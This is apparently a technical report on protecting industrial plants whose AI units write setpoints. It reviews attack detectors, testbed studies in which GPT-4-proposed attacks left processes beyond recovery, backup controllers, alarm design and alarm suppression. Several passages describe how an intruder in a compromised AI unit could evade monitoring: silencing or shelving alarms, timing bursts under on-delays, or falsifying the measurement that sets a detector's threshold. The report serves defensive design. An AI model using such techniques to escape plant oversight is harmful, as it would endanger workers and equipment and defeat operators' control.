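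A detector that uses only the process residual can miss a compromised controller. Lesi and colleagues simulated a car with automatic lane keeping and injected false steering commands. The car left its lane, but the process residual did not change, because the car was responding normally to the commands it received. The controller residual clearly revealed the attack.

The team then tested 13 scenarios on the real motor, most of them attacks that changed a signal by 10%. They added a residual for the motor's electric current and matched each pattern of alarms to a cause. With no load on the motor, tampering inside the controller affected only the controller residual. False commands from another machine on the network affected all three residuals. This distinction would be useful for an AI unit, because disconnecting it does not stop another machine from impersonating it. The method could not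 distinguish tampering inside the sensor from tampering inside the actuator.

A heavier load on the motor also raised the process residual and could look like an attack. The detector therefore used the measured current to raise its threshold when the load increased. A plant could use its feed rate in the same way. But an intruder who can falsify the measurement that sets the threshold can make the detector less sensitive, so that sensor needs protection too.

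The motor's controller used a short PID formula, so its correct output was easy to calculate. For an AI unit, the plant would need to run the identical copy of the model described earlier on separate hardware with the same inputs. The copy should receive the readings directly from the sensors and the commands from the PLC, because the AI unit's host could falsify both.

Physical balances can help locate a false reading. If flow meters show 10 cubic metres of liquid entering a tank every hour and 9 leaving, the level should rise. If the level sensor shows no change, at least one of the three instruments is wrong or the tank is leaking. A second balance that includes only one of those instruments can narrow the search. Blakely and colleagues describe an Argonne program called PRO-AID that combines many such balances and ranks the possible causes by probability. They acknowledge that faults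 and attacks can break the same balances. The method can therefore identify a suspect instrument without showing whether someone tampered with it.

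## Testbed experiments: whether the plant recovers after detection

The time budget predicts whether a plant can still recover when the alarm arrives, but it relies on estimated rates and delays. On a testbed, which connects real controllers to a small or simulated process, researchers can let an attack run until the alarm, start the recovery and see whether the plant recovers.

### Too late to recover

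In *RISK*, Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026) used three testbeds to look for plant states that are "too late to recover", where the process has already gone too far even though the alarm works and the staff respond correctly.

Their definition of a recoverable state is based on the plant's own recovery procedure, which has a target condition, such as a tank level back in its normal range, and a deadline for reaching it. A state is recoverable if the procedure, started at the moment of detection, meets that deadline without violating the limit it should protect or any other limit its actions affect. Otherwise, it is too late to recover.

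In one scenario at the water-treatment testbed, a tank could hold 100 units and the alarm threshold was 90. The alarm logic and the response ran in cycles, so the level had reached 96 when recovery began. The inlet valve took about 3 seconds to close, and the level was rising by about 1.5 units a second:

96 + 3 × 1.5 = 100.5

The tank overflowed. To prevent this, the valve would have had to start closing before the level passed 95.5. Abbas and colleagues call this kind of failure "recovery-infeasible".

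In a "recovery-unsafe" failure, the recovery causes the damage. One procedure at the chemical testbed relieved a reactor's pressure by fully opening a vent, which released about 18 kilograms of gas a second into a pipe designed for about 15. Pressure in the pipe passed its limit after about 12 seconds, while the reactor took about 40 seconds to reach a safe pressure. A fixed emergency response, such as full cooling or full venting, can therefore be wrong if nobody has checked it against the equipment downstream.

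The recoverable set in the mathematical work depends on what the backup controller can do, whereas this test by Abbas and colleagues judges only the procedure the plant has in place. A better procedure or an SIS might still save a process that they class as too late to recover. They count an emergency shutdown as a failed recovery because the procedure should have made it unnecessary.

### The 517 scenarios

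The simulated intruder had remote access to the PLCs and could change some of the readings, actuator commands and setpoints they used, but only within the configured limits. It could not alter the control program, the alarms, the recovery procedure or the safety systems, and it lost all access once it was detected. An automated agent then carried out the prescribed recovery.

One testbed was a physical miniature factory with a Siemens PLC. The other two, a chemical plant and a water-treatment plant, used real PLCs to control simulated processes. None of the three had an independent safety instrumented system.

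To find scenarios, the RISK software combines the rules in the PLC program, the alarm settings and the recovery procedures into one model. It also searches operating records for conditions in which the plant comes close to a limit or recovers slowly. The language model GPT-4 proposes attacks intended to cause those conditions, and the software discards any that break the rules. The researchers screened the remaining scenarios on virtual PLCs, then ran validated ones on the testbeds.

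| Testbed | Scenarios | Too late to recover | Too late after strengthening | Median margin at detection (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature factory | 188 | 137 (73%) | 38 (20%) | 5 s (1–12 s) |
| Chemical plant | 171 | 132 (77%) | 39 (23%) | 18 s (1–45 s) |
| Water treatment | 158 | 123 (78%) | 34 (22%) | 7 s (4–16 s) |
| All three | 517 | 392 (76%) | 111 (21%) | – |

Of the 392 failures, 222 were recovery-infeasible and 170 were recovery-unsafe. In the failed cases, the time left at detection (the margin in the table) was too short for the procedure to finish. An operator could hardly read an alarm and choose a response in 5 seconds, so a plant with margins like these would have to automate the disconnection and the first recovery actions.

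RISK searched for attacks that leave the plant beyond recovery, so the 76% mainly measures how well the search works, not how often real attacks have this effect. Abbas and colleagues also ran two other attack generators under the same rules, neither of which takes recovery into account. It was too late to recover in only 35 of 510 scenarios from one (7%) and 41 of 525 from the other (8%). These figures aren't base rates either, since real intruders don't choose their attacks the way a generator does, but they show that the problem can arise even when attacks aren't chosen to prevent recovery.

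The search also depended on inside knowledge. The share of scenarios that ended too late fell from 76% to 40% without the model of the plant's rules, to 51% without the patterns from operating records, and to 14% when the search had only the goal and neither source of knowledge. An intruder who has not seen the control program, the procedures or the records would probably succeed less often too. This is a reason to store those files where the AI unit's host cannot read them, although the unit may need some of the operating records to do its job.

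### Better detectors and earlier alarms

Abbas and colleagues replayed the 392 failures with two published attack detectors switched on. SAIN, an earlier design by a team that included Abbas and Xu, checks rules that should hold in each state of the process. It raised the alarm early enough to keep recovery possible in 111 cases (28%), compared with 77 (20%) for a detector based on the physics of the process. These are hard cases, because the testbeds' own alarms had already failed on all of them. If a plant chose either detector by its detection rate alone, the alarm could come too late for recovery in most cases like these.

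Strengthening the whole response helped more. The researchers set alarms to sound earlier, limited how fast actuators could move, and added graduated recovery actions. They based these measures on the system specifications and general safety practice, and did not tailor them to the attacks. When they repeated all 517 scenarios, the number that ended too late fell from 392 to 111 (21% of the scenarios).

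That improvement may be somewhat overstated. Abbas and colleagues found the scenarios by searching for weaknesses in the original settings, and they did not repeat the search on the new ones. An intruder who knew the new settings could probably find weaknesses in them. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for the strengthened testbeds, which a control room would need before adopting the earlier alarms.

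Rate limits can also hinder recovery. In one chemical scenario, the reactor was 2 °C below its trip temperature at detection and heating by 0.5 °C a second, which left 4 seconds. The coolant valve was rate-limited to avoid damaging pressure surges in the pipes, so it took about 2.7 seconds to open fully. The coolant then needed more time to take effect, and the reactor passed its trip temperature. Where the equipment allows it, engineers could give the AI unit a lower rate limit than the backup controller, so that the controller can correct a bad change faster than the unit can make one. The study did not test this arrangement.

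### Why an AI unit raises the same problem

The intruder in these experiments wrote directly to the PLCs, and no testbed contained an AI unit. The results are still relevant to AI units, because a unit that writes setpoints or valve commands has much the same access. Its changes pass through an approved connection and stay within configured limits, and operators expect it to make small adjustments throughout the day. An intruder who takes over the unit would not need another way to write to the PLC.

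In the experiments, the intruder lost access as soon as the attack was detected, which corresponds to disconnecting the unit immediately. A real plant needs time to decide to disconnect it and to make the switch. An AI unit may also leave less margin before an attack, for example if it saves energy by running a process close to a limit.

The results apply less to an advisory unit or one confined to a narrow band. To check whether such a unit could still take the process beyond recovery, engineers can run the same kind of search with the unit's actual permissions instead of the intruder's.

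### The fertiliser plant's boiler

Abbas and colleagues also applied RISK to the steam boiler of a commercial fertiliser plant. The plant supplied the boiler's PLC program, its safety and detection logic, the operators' recovery guidelines and 12 days of operating records. The researchers worked offline, with a virtual PLC and a simulator, and sent no commands to the live boiler.

The boiler has to keep enough water in its steam drum. When the level falls below an alarm threshold, the recovery procedure reduces the burner's firing rate and lets in more feedwater. If the level keeps falling, the protection system shuts the boiler down.

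In the scenario RISK found, simulated tampering lowered the water level without breaking any operating limit. The detection system detected the attack when the level crossed the alarm threshold and immediately revoked the intruder's access. The recovery procedure then ran exactly as the plant had specified, but the level kept falling until it reached the emergency threshold and the boiler shut down.

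The protection system worked, so this was a failure of continuity, an unplanned stop in production. That may be enough for an intruder who wants to halt a plant. An AI unit's disconnection switch could work perfectly in the same situation and the plant would still stop.

The plant's operators and engineers confirmed that the problem was relevant to their boiler and changed their guidance. It now calls for earlier intervention and for staff to verify that valves respond. It also revises the controller tuning and adds regular inspection and calibration of the actuators needed for recovery. Abbas and colleagues do not report repeating the analysis with the new guidance, so it is unknown how much margin the changes regained.

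### CyFence: a protected check and a backup controller

The RISK experiments assumed the plant's detection and recovery. Longari and colleagues built both into the controller's own chip. Their CyFence design uses a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that ordinary programs cannot read or change, and runs the working controller outside it. They prefer to keep the protected part small because simple code is easier to verify, and they note that this matters even more when the controller uses machine learning.

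On every control cycle, the protected code first receives the sensor readings and stores a safe copy. The controller computes its command, and the protected code checks that it arrived on time. It then checks whether the process is moving towards its setpoint as a model of the healthy loop predicts. The permitted range at time t is

setpoint ± e^(−ω·ξ·t)

where ω describes how quickly the loop responds and ξ how strongly it damps oscillations. The range narrows as time passes, because a healthy loop should settle. If the process leaves the range, the protected code hands control to a simpler backup controller, which should have no connection through which an attacker could reach it.

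Longari and colleagues tested the design in a simulation of a car's anti-lock brakes and measured the added computing time separately on a real microcontroller. The check took 502 microseconds per cycle when the chip calculated the range and 27 microseconds when it looked the values up in a stored table. The brake controller has 5,000 microseconds for each cycle, so the check used about 10% of the available time with calculation and about 0.5% with the table.

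Detection took 0.18 to 0.88 seconds across the tests, or 35 to 176 control cycles. In the braking simulation, the car needed 62.9 metres to slow from 35 to 5 metres per second without an attack. The table shows how much further it travelled when an intruder altered the controller's setpoint.

| Size of the change | Detection time | Extra distance without CyFence | Extra distance with CyFence |
|---|---|---|---|
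| Small | 0.88 s | 0.8 m | 0.7 m |
| Medium | 0.29 s | 9.0 m | 1.3 m |
| Large | 0.18 s | 27.8 m | 1.0 m |

The backup prevented nearly all the harm from the largest change. With CyFence running, the medium change did the most damage, because it was strong enough to lengthen the braking but took longer to detect. Operators who test a plant's switch only against extreme outputs could therefore miss the most damaging cases.

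The brakes are an easier case than an industrial process, partly because their loop is fast. Longari and colleagues warn that detection can be slower in loops that respond slowly. According to the formula, the permitted range shrinks to a tenth of its initial width after 2.3 ÷ (ω·ξ) seconds. This takes 2.3 seconds if ω·ξ is 1 per second, but about 38 minutes if it is 0.001 per second, a plausible value for a large heated tank.

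The check also needs a trusted setpoint. For the brakes, engineers can store the correct value in the protected area. If an AI unit chooses a new setpoint every few minutes, the protected code cannot independently verify whether a value such as 78 °C is an improvement or an attack. CyFence is therefore better suited to an AI unit that drives a valve towards a fixed setpoint than to one that writes setpoints. It also assumes that readings from external sensors are genuine.

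### EAIRS: automated responses on computers and networks

Withdrawing the AI unit's influence leaves its host to deal with. Elicha and Lopez, in *Dispatching advanced and adaptive intrusion responses for IIoT-based systems*, automated that kind of response. Their system, EAIRS, receives alerts from an intrusion detector that monitors each device's processor use, memory and network traffic. It then chooses one of five actions:

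- do nothing, in case the alert is false
- allow outgoing traffic only to known destinations
- allow traffic only to and from known destinations
- freeze current login sessions and accept only certificates in place of passwords
- stop every program that is not on an approved list

In EAIRS, expert rules handle familiar alerts and move to a tougher action if the problem persists. EAIRS keeps a trust score from 0 to 100 for each action and lowers it when another alert soon follows that action. If the score for the chosen action falls too low, or the alert is unfamiliar, a second module takes over. That module learned by trial and error, with a reward that depends on how well an action worked, how much it disrupts the device and how critical the device is. After a waiting period, EAIRS restores the device's earlier configuration.

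Elicha and Lopez tested EAIRS on a laboratory model of a power-generation site, with a Siemens PLC, a second PLC based on a Raspberry Pi, and sensors and field devices. When an attacker tried to guess a device's password, EAIRS responded after about 4 minutes on average and stopped the attempt. When an attacker who already had a valid password downloaded malicious software, it responded after about 0.8 minutes on average. The detector missed the initial network scans, the login with valid credentials and the attacker's search through the device's files, so EAIRS did not respond to them.

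An attempt to copy data out of the device was harder to stop. EAIRS restricted the traffic after about half a minute, but the attacker noticed and began reversing the firewall changes. Recovery took about 7 minutes and required all four active measures, ending with login restrictions and the shutdown of unapproved programs. The attacker could undo the first measures because they were settings on a machine the attacker already controlled.

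"Recovery" here means that the device's computing load and traffic returned to normal. Elicha and Lopez did not measure effects on a physical process, such as changes in temperature or level. On an AI unit, two of the measures could fail to stop bad setpoints. The traffic limits would let the commands through because the PLC would be a known destination, and the unit's program would be on the approved list even if an intruder had tampered with its model. EAIRS could support the later steps of a disconnection, but the plant would still need to withdraw the unit's write permission in the control system. Elicha and Lopez intend EAIRS as a first response that gives human experts time to investigate.

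### Switching a chemical process to simpler controllers

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, have studied the handover on simulated chemical processes. Their designs have two tiers of controllers. The upper tier is a model predictive controller, which uses a model of the plant to plan its next moves, and the lower tier is a set of simple linear controllers. Kadakia, Suryavanshi and colleagues explain in *Integrating machine learning detection and encrypted control for enhanced cybersecurity* that the upper tier improves performance and the lower tier stabilises the process. An AI unit with a conventional backup would have the same structure.

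Kadakia (2024), in *Integrated Encrypted Model Predictive Control Systems for Cyber-Resilient Operation of Nonlinear Processes*, tested the arrangement on two simulated stirred-tank reactors in series. The linear controllers work directly on encrypted readings, so an intruder on their computer would not see the real values. A neural network monitors for attacks. Two of the tests included an attack starting 23 minutes into the run, one on the upper tier's commands and the other on the readings it received. After detection, the control system removed the upper tier and ran both reactors with the lower tier alone. Kadakia concludes from the simulations that the designs improve operational safety.

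*A cyber‐secure control‐detector architecture for nonlinear processes* describes an earlier design from the same university, which used two reactors and a separator. The upper tier relied on networked sensors that an attacker could falsify, while the lower tier was assumed to be secure. After a neural network detected the attack, switching to the lower tier let the control system bring the process back to its steady state.

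Both designs switch only after a detector recognises an attack, so the upper tier stays in control if the detector misses one. *A Data-Driven Safety Preserving Control Architecture for Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) avoids this dependence. A module on the plant side tests each incoming command and calculates the worst state the process could reach in the next step. If that state lies outside the region the normal controller can handle, an emergency controller takes over and brings the process to a small safe region within a fixed number of steps. The emergency controller stays in control until the attack ends and then hands control back automatically. This automatic return would not suit a compromised AI unit.

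All these designs also need at least one actuator that the attacker does not control. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) examined this on a Fischertechnik sorting line, where pushers move coloured parts into their storage places. After detection, the line should switch to manual sorting so that work can continue. When the attacker controlled one of the two pushing actions, a recovery strategy could use the other, but no strategy could guarantee recovery when the attacker controlled both. An AI unit that writes to both the heating and the cooling valve of a reactor could create the same problem if disconnecting it does not fully remove the attacker's access.

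### From a testbed to a working plant

Testbeds include delays that calculations can easily omit. A PLC evaluates its alarms only once per cycle, a valve takes seconds to close, and a crane needs room to stop. In one scenario at the miniature factory, a crane was about 35 millimetres from a shelf at detection. It travelled 21 millimetres before the stop command took effect and needed another 22 to brake, so it hit the shelf.

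It is uncertain how much of this applies to a full-sized plant. The miniature factory was the only one of the three RISK testbeds with a physical process, and its parts are small and fast. A large vessel heats and fills more slowly, which leaves more time, but its valves also take longer to move, and one unit's recovery can disturb others that a testbed does not include. Margins of 5 to 18 seconds therefore don't predict those in a refinery. Engineers have to measure their own, as those at the fertiliser plant did for its boiler.

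An automated agent carried out the RISK recoveries without a human operator. It never hesitated or misread a screen, so a real crew following the same procedure would often start later. But the agent could not improvise, while an experienced operator might notice the trend before the alarm or use a valve that the procedure does not mention. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that operators cannot make a valve move faster than its design allows.

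More complete testbeds could narrow these gaps. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes one that connects a full-scope nuclear training simulator to industrial PLCs, and uses it to study the water-level control of a steam generator. The researchers synchronised the simulator and PLCs so that the simulated plant behaves identically whichever one runs the loop. Because such simulators are built to train operators, researchers could also use one to measure how a crew handles the loss of a compromised controller, including how long the crew takes to decide what to do.

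## Alarm standards and plant records: designing the alarms

In the RISK experiments, an automated agent began the recovery as soon as the alarm sounded. A human operator may see the same alarm in a list with dozens of others and have to work out which one matters. Since 1999, the process industries have had published rules for keeping such lists short, and they apply equally well to alarms about an AI unit.

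### What counts as an alarm

The main rules are in three closely related documents. ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, appeared in 2009 and in a second edition in 2016. ISA planned to begin the next revision in 2022, so a plant should check for a newer edition. The International Electrotechnical Commission based its own standard, IEC 62682, on ISA-18.2. Its current edition is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), and European countries had until 12 January 2026 to withdraw national standards that conflict with it. The oldest of the three is a guide for engineers called EEMUA 191, now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). (EEMUA is an association of companies that own and run industrial plants.)

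ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A message that requires no response is therefore not an alarm. EEMUA has separate categories for such messages, including alerts, events and prompts.

Engineers apply this test in a review called rationalisation. For each proposed alarm, a team writes down what could cause it, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long they have to do it. If the team cannot name an action, it removes the alarm. "Tank temperature above 73 °C" passes, because the operator can reduce the steam. "AI unit has changed the setpoint" fails if the unit does this every few minutes and the operator only has to note it.

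The time available runs from the alarm to the last moment when a response would still prevent the consequence. In that time the operator has to detect the problem, diagnose it and respond, which are the three stages IEC uses. The process then needs time to react. A more severe consequence or a shorter time available raises the alarm's priority.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

The automation supplier Emerson published a table of typical targets, many of them copied from EEMUA. The action limit is the level at which a plant should start fixing its alarm system.

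| Measure, per operator | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | under 288 | over 432 |
| Alarms per hour | under 12 | over 18 |
| Alarms per 10 minutes, on average | 1–2 | over 3 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | over 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 5% |
| Low-priority share | about 80% | under 50% |
| Medium-priority share | about 15% | over 25% |
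| High-priority share | about 5% | over 15% |

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. ISA-18.2 suggests counting a flood from the first 10-minute interval with more than 10 alarms until the first interval with fewer than 5.

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 shows why these limits exist. A lightning storm had disturbed the plant about five hours earlier. Operators kept pumping liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that investigated, lists several further causes in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. The screens gave no overview of the process, staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, and the number of alarms made operators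 respond less effectively.

HSE's information sheet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000) reports that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or about 25 times the present limit of 10 in 10 minutes. The sheet also reports that the accident injured 26 people and caused about £48 million in damage. The priorities did not help the operators choose which alarms to handle first, because 87% of the plant's 2,040 alarms were shown as high priority, according to HSE's briefing note on alarm handling. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) concluded that plants should document the operator's response to each alarm and limit the total to what one person can monitor.

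Plants still give high priority to too many alarms. In a student thesis, Hills compared alarm data from two companies with the three documents and found that high priority was about five to six times as common as the standard level. If that level is 5%, about 25% to 30% of the alarms had high priority. Two companies are a small sample, but the same habit would affect an AI unit's alarms, because the people assigning priorities are likely to see any alarm containing the word "intrusion" as urgent.

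The targets also help a plant set its false-alarm budget, the rate of false alarms it decides in advance to accept. The 0.1% detector from the earlier examples would raise about 2.9 false alarms a day, only 1% of the 288 daily alarms an operator can receive. But under the recommended spread of priorities, only about 14 of those 288 should be high priority. If the plant gave the detector's alarms high priority, false ones would take up a fifth of that allowance.

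### Sorting the AI unit's events

The test in the three documents can be applied to a compromised AI unit, although none of them was written for one. An event should be an alarm if the operator has to act on the process in time. If someone else has to act, it should be an alert to that person, and if nobody has to act soon, a log entry is enough. The following allocation is an inference from that test for a unit that writes setpoints or drives a valve.

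| Event | Operator | Security team |
|---|---|---|
| One detector flags possible tampering | Nothing | Alert |
| Two different kinds of evidence agree, and the plant requires confirmation before disconnecting | Alarm | Alert |
| Automatic disconnection | Alarm, usually medium priority | Alert |
| Failed transfer to the backup controller | Alarm, high priority | Alert |
| Backup controller saturated | Alarm, priority set by the time left | Log only |
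| Unit reconnected with approval | Log only | Log only |
| Unit reconnected without approval | Alarm, high priority | Alert |

A single detector flag stays off the operator's alarm list because it is almost always false and calls for no change to the process. Agreement between a process-based detector and a failed model check belongs on the list if the operator has to decide whether to disconnect the unit. The plant should use its severity scale to record how strongly it suspects an intrusion. That suspicion should not set the alarm's priority by itself, because priority also depends on how long the operator has to respond. A confirmed intruder in a unit that only gives advice may leave the operator an hour, while a non-malicious fault in a valve controller may leave two minutes.

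A saturated controller has already moved its valve fully open or fully closed and cannot correct any further. A backup in this state may be working properly and still lose control of the process, so the operator has to intervene in another way, such as by cutting the feed. Saturation needs an alarm even if the disconnection went well.

A failed transfer is the most urgent event in the table. In the earlier reactor example, the control system switches to the backup after 62 seconds. Suppose it then waits 5 seconds to see whether the cooling valve follows the backup's commands. If the valve does not move, the temperature will have reached about 188.4 °C and will still be rising by 0.05 °C a second. Cooling has to start before the temperature reaches 195.5 °C to avoid a shutdown, so the operator has 143 seconds to start it by hand.

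### An alarm record for a disconnection

Rationalisation produces a written record for each alarm, which the operator can open from the alarm list. The record below is for the heated tank and an AI unit that writes the tank's setpoint. The numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | TANK TEMP: AI UNIT DISCONNECTED, CHECK SETPOINT |
| Condition | The control system has stopped accepting the unit's setpoints, and the steam valve follows the ordinary controller |
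| Possible causes | Suspected intrusion, lost heartbeat, or a setpoint outside the permitted range |
| Consequence | If the unit's last setpoint was wrong, the liquid may pass 75 °C and spoil |
| Action | Compare the setpoint with the printed table for the present production rate. Enter the table's value if they differ. Check on the independent thermometer that the temperature moves towards it. Leave the unit disconnected and call the security team. |
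| If the action fails | Put the steam valve in manual and follow the high-temperature procedure |
| Time allowed | 10 minutes |
| Priority | Medium |

The time allowed for the operator to respond is based on the worst plausible case. Suppose the tank has already warmed to 72 °C when the control system disconnects the unit, and the wrong setpoint heats it by 0.25 °C a minute. It will reach 75 °C in 12 minutes. A new setpoint takes about 2 minutes to have an effect, so the operator has 10 minutes to act. If the control system restored a trusted setpoint by itself, the operator would have less to do and the alarm could have low priority.

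The text names the equipment, the event and the first action, in that order. It omits the detector and its score because they would not help the operator run the tank. The record also has the operator check an independent thermometer, because the control system at Milford Haven showed a valve as open when it was shut. The table is printed because an intruder may have changed the electronic one.

### Deadband, delay, first-out and grouping

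Even a justified alarm can become a nuisance if the signal hovers around its limit. A deadband prevents this by using one value to switch the alarm on and a lower one to switch it off. For a high alarm with limit L and deadband h, the rule (called hysteresis) is

active when the reading is at or above L; cleared when the reading falls below L − h

Suppose the tank's high-temperature alarm has a limit of 73 °C and the control system reads the temperature every 10 seconds:

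72.8, 73.1, 72.9, 73.2, 72.8, 73.0, 72.7, 73.1, 72.4

Without a deadband, the alarm sounds four times in 80 seconds, a rate of 180 an hour from a single sensor. With a deadband of 0.5 °C, it sounds once, at 73.1 °C, and clears at 72.4 °C, the first reading below 72.5 °C. A deadband of 5 °C would be too wide. The alarm would clear only below 68 °C, so with the tank held at 70 °C it would stay on the screen indefinitely, and the operator would learn to ignore it.

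An on-delay makes the alarm wait until the reading has stayed at or above the limit for a set time. With a 30-second delay, the readings above would cause no alarm, since no peak lasts that long. However, the delay also leaves the operator less time to respond: in the reactor example, a 60-second on-delay would reduce the time to confirm a disconnection from 148 seconds to 88. An intruder who knew the delay could also push the process in bursts slightly shorter than it. A deadband does not delay the alarm at the start of an event, so engineers should try it first on an alarm with a short response time.

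EEMUA's tables of default settings for deadbands and timers are only a starting point, because a noisy sensor needs a wider deadband than a steady one. A disconnection alarm needs neither a deadband nor a timer if the switch stays on the backup controller until a person releases it, because the alarm then cannot switch on and off with an unreliable heartbeat.

First-out indication marks the alarm that arrived first in a burst. If the log shows "AI link lost" at 14:02:10.1, "AI heartbeat lost" at 14:02:13.1 and "AI unit disconnected" at 14:02:13.2, the first-out marker is on the lost link, which suggests a network fault. If "model check failed" came first, tampering would be more likely. The order does not prove the cause, because an intruder can also cut a link. The time stamps must come from a clock that the AI unit's host cannot change.

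Grouping puts alarms that need the same response on one line. A lost link, a lost heartbeat and an unresponsive host could all appear as "AI unit unavailable", with the details one click away. The operator could miss a new problem that joins a group they have already acknowledged, so the alarm should sound again when this happens. A failed transfer should never be part of the group.

### One disconnection, twenty-five alarms

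An AI unit often writes to several loops, so one disconnection can set off alarms in all of them. For example, if the control system disconnects a unit that sends setpoints to six controllers, each controller may report a lost heartbeat, an invalid setpoint source and a change of mode. The host and its network link add four fault messages. Two loops may also drift far enough from their setpoints to need attention.

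| Alarm | Without suppression | With suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat lost | 6 | 0 |
| Setpoint source invalid | 6 | 0 |
| Controller changed mode | 6 | 0 |
| Host and link faults | 4 | 0 |
| Process away from setpoint | 2 | 2 |
| AI unit disconnected | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 3 |

Twenty-five alarms within a minute or so are a flood by themselves, and only two of them are about the process. State-based suppression hides 22 of the other 23 and keeps the one that reports the disconnection. The control system detects that the plant is running without the AI unit and hides the alarms that engineers have listed in advance as normal consequences of that state, but it still records them.

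A safe rule is to enter the suppression state only when the switch is on the backup controller and the measured valve position follows the backup's commands. If the control system relied on the switch position alone, it could hide alarms while nothing was controlling the valve. Engineers should suppress only messages about the AI unit and its connections. Temperature, pressure, level and flow alarms stay active, as do alarms for a failed transfer, a saturated backup or a faulty shared sensor, and any alarm from the SIS.

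If the valve stops following the backup, the suppression rule no longer applies, and all 22 hidden alarms could appear in a second flood just as the operator has to deal with the failed transfer. The control system should raise the failed-transfer alarm first and show the others as one grouped line.

### Suppression that an intruder can use

An intruder could silence or delay alarms with the functions that control systems provide for suppressing and adjusting them. An operator can "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a limited time, and maintenance staff can take one out of service. Someone with engineering access can raise the limit, widen the deadband or lengthen the delay, so that the alarm appears to be working but sounds too late. The strengthened alarms in the experiments by Abbas and colleagues prevented many failures, but the simulated intruder could not alter them.

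It is better to make suppression hard to misuse and easy to notice than to remove it. Cary and Cebul warn about deliberate false alarms, and without suppression an intruder who cannot silence an alarm may still be able to hide it among them.

The first protection is the short list of suppressible alarms. If an intruder forges the "AI unit disconnected" state in the example, the operator loses 22 messages about the unit but none about the process. The second is to block the AI unit's account from shelving alarms or changing their settings. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated chemical plant in which language-model agents respond to faults. The plant has 22 process alarms, eight control loops and 11 independent safety functions, and the agents may not bypass the safety functions. A plant with such an agent should also let it read alarms but not silence them.

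Every suppression should leave a record of the alarm's name, the time, the account responsible, the reason and the planned end. CISA advises plants to log an AI system under a separate identity from people and other machines, which would show whether the unit or an operator had made a change. The control system should send each record at once to a separate computer that accepts new entries but lets no one on the plant network edit old ones. IEC's standard has sections on unauthorised suppression and on monitoring alarm settings. To apply these sections to an AI unit, a plant could automatically compare the alarm settings in use with an approved copy stored elsewhere every day.

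A log reveals misuse only if somebody reads it. Operators can review the list of hidden alarms at each shift change, and the security team should receive an alert when someone suppresses a high-priority alarm or many alarms in a short time. Requiring a second person's approval is sensible for high-priority alarms but would be a burden for low-priority ones, because operators under pressure need to clear nuisance alarms quickly.

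The most important alarms also need a path that does not depend on the AI unit. A small panel of labelled lamps, called an annunciator, can show "AI unit disconnected", "transfer failed" and "temperature high" using signals wired directly from the PLC or from separate sensors. Engineers can design the circuit to carry current in normal operation and light the lamp when the current stops, so that a cut wire causes an alarm. The panel is less flexible than a screen, and wiring is expensive, which is a reason to reserve it for a few signals. It gives no extra protection against a falsified reading if it shares a sensor with the control system, or against a compromised PLC if its signal comes from that PLC.

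### Whether cyber alerts belong on the operator's screen

One reason to show security alarms to operators is that the operator on a night shift may be the only person able to act within minutes. A small plant may have no security staff on duty. An operator who doesn't know about a suspected intrusion may also keep trusting a falsified reading. Operators also know things that a security analyst cannot see from the network, such as that a strange flow reading comes from a pump test.

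The case against sending cyber alerts to the operator is that most of them don't meet the definition of an alarm. An operator who sees "Unfamiliar device contacted the AI host" has no action to take on the process. IEC's standard covers every alarm that reaches the operator through the control system, so alarms from security products are also subject to the limits on alarm rates. An intruder with access to the operator's screens could also read the alert and learn that someone has noticed the intrusion. In one of Elicha and Lopez's tests, the attacker noticed the new traffic restrictions and began reversing them.

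CISA's guidance can support either side. In an example about a predictive-maintenance system, CISA says that tools for monitoring the AI should ideally be part of the operators' existing screens. But it also warns that alarm errors from AI distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, and its sample requirements for such a system call for false alarms to be rare and to come with enough context to act on. The example concerns how well an AI with read-only access performs, so it offers little guidance on where to send evidence of an intruder.

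Much of the disagreement disappears if the operator's screen shows the action to take, such as "stop using the AI unit's advice" or "check setpoint", and the security team receives the evidence, such as network addresses, file checks and detector scores. A silent status field can show whether the unit is connected, disconnected or under investigation. If an intruder may be watching the screens, the security team can telephone the control room instead, using a number and wording agreed in advance. Dividing the information this way is a design judgement, and it depends on somebody answering the security alerts. A plant without security staff at night should send the alerts to a named person on call, and to the shift supervisor if that person does not respond within a fixed time.

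## Severity scales: defining low, medium and high and what each triggers

Someone on call who receives an alert about the AI unit has to judge how serious it is, often with little evidence. A severity level helps only if the plant has already decided what it means and how people should respond. Plants also use "high" in several other ratings, each of which measures something different.

### Four ratings that are easy to confuse

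| Rating | What it grades | Scale | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity level | A suspected intrusion | Low, medium, high | During the incident, as evidence and time change |
| Alarm priority | How soon the operator must respond to an alarm | Usually low, medium, high | When engineers review the alarm |
| CVSS score | A flaw in a product | 0 to 10 | When analysts reassess the flaw |
| IEC 62443 security level | How strong an attacker a system can resist | 1 to 4 | When engineers redesign the system |

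The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates vulnerabilities scored from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and those scored 9.0 or above as critical. IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems, defines security levels by the threats they protect against, from accidental or casual misuse at level 1 to skilled attackers with extensive resources at level 4. A higher security level therefore means stronger protection, unlike a higher CVSS score, which means a more severe vulnerability.

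If nobody has exploited a flaw in an AI unit's host, there is no incident severity to grade, even if the flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8. If an intruder does exploit it but the unit only gives advice, the incident may have medium severity while the operator's alarm has low priority, because the process needs no quick response. The four tiers in Blakely's detector study instead grade how far the altered readings strayed from normal.

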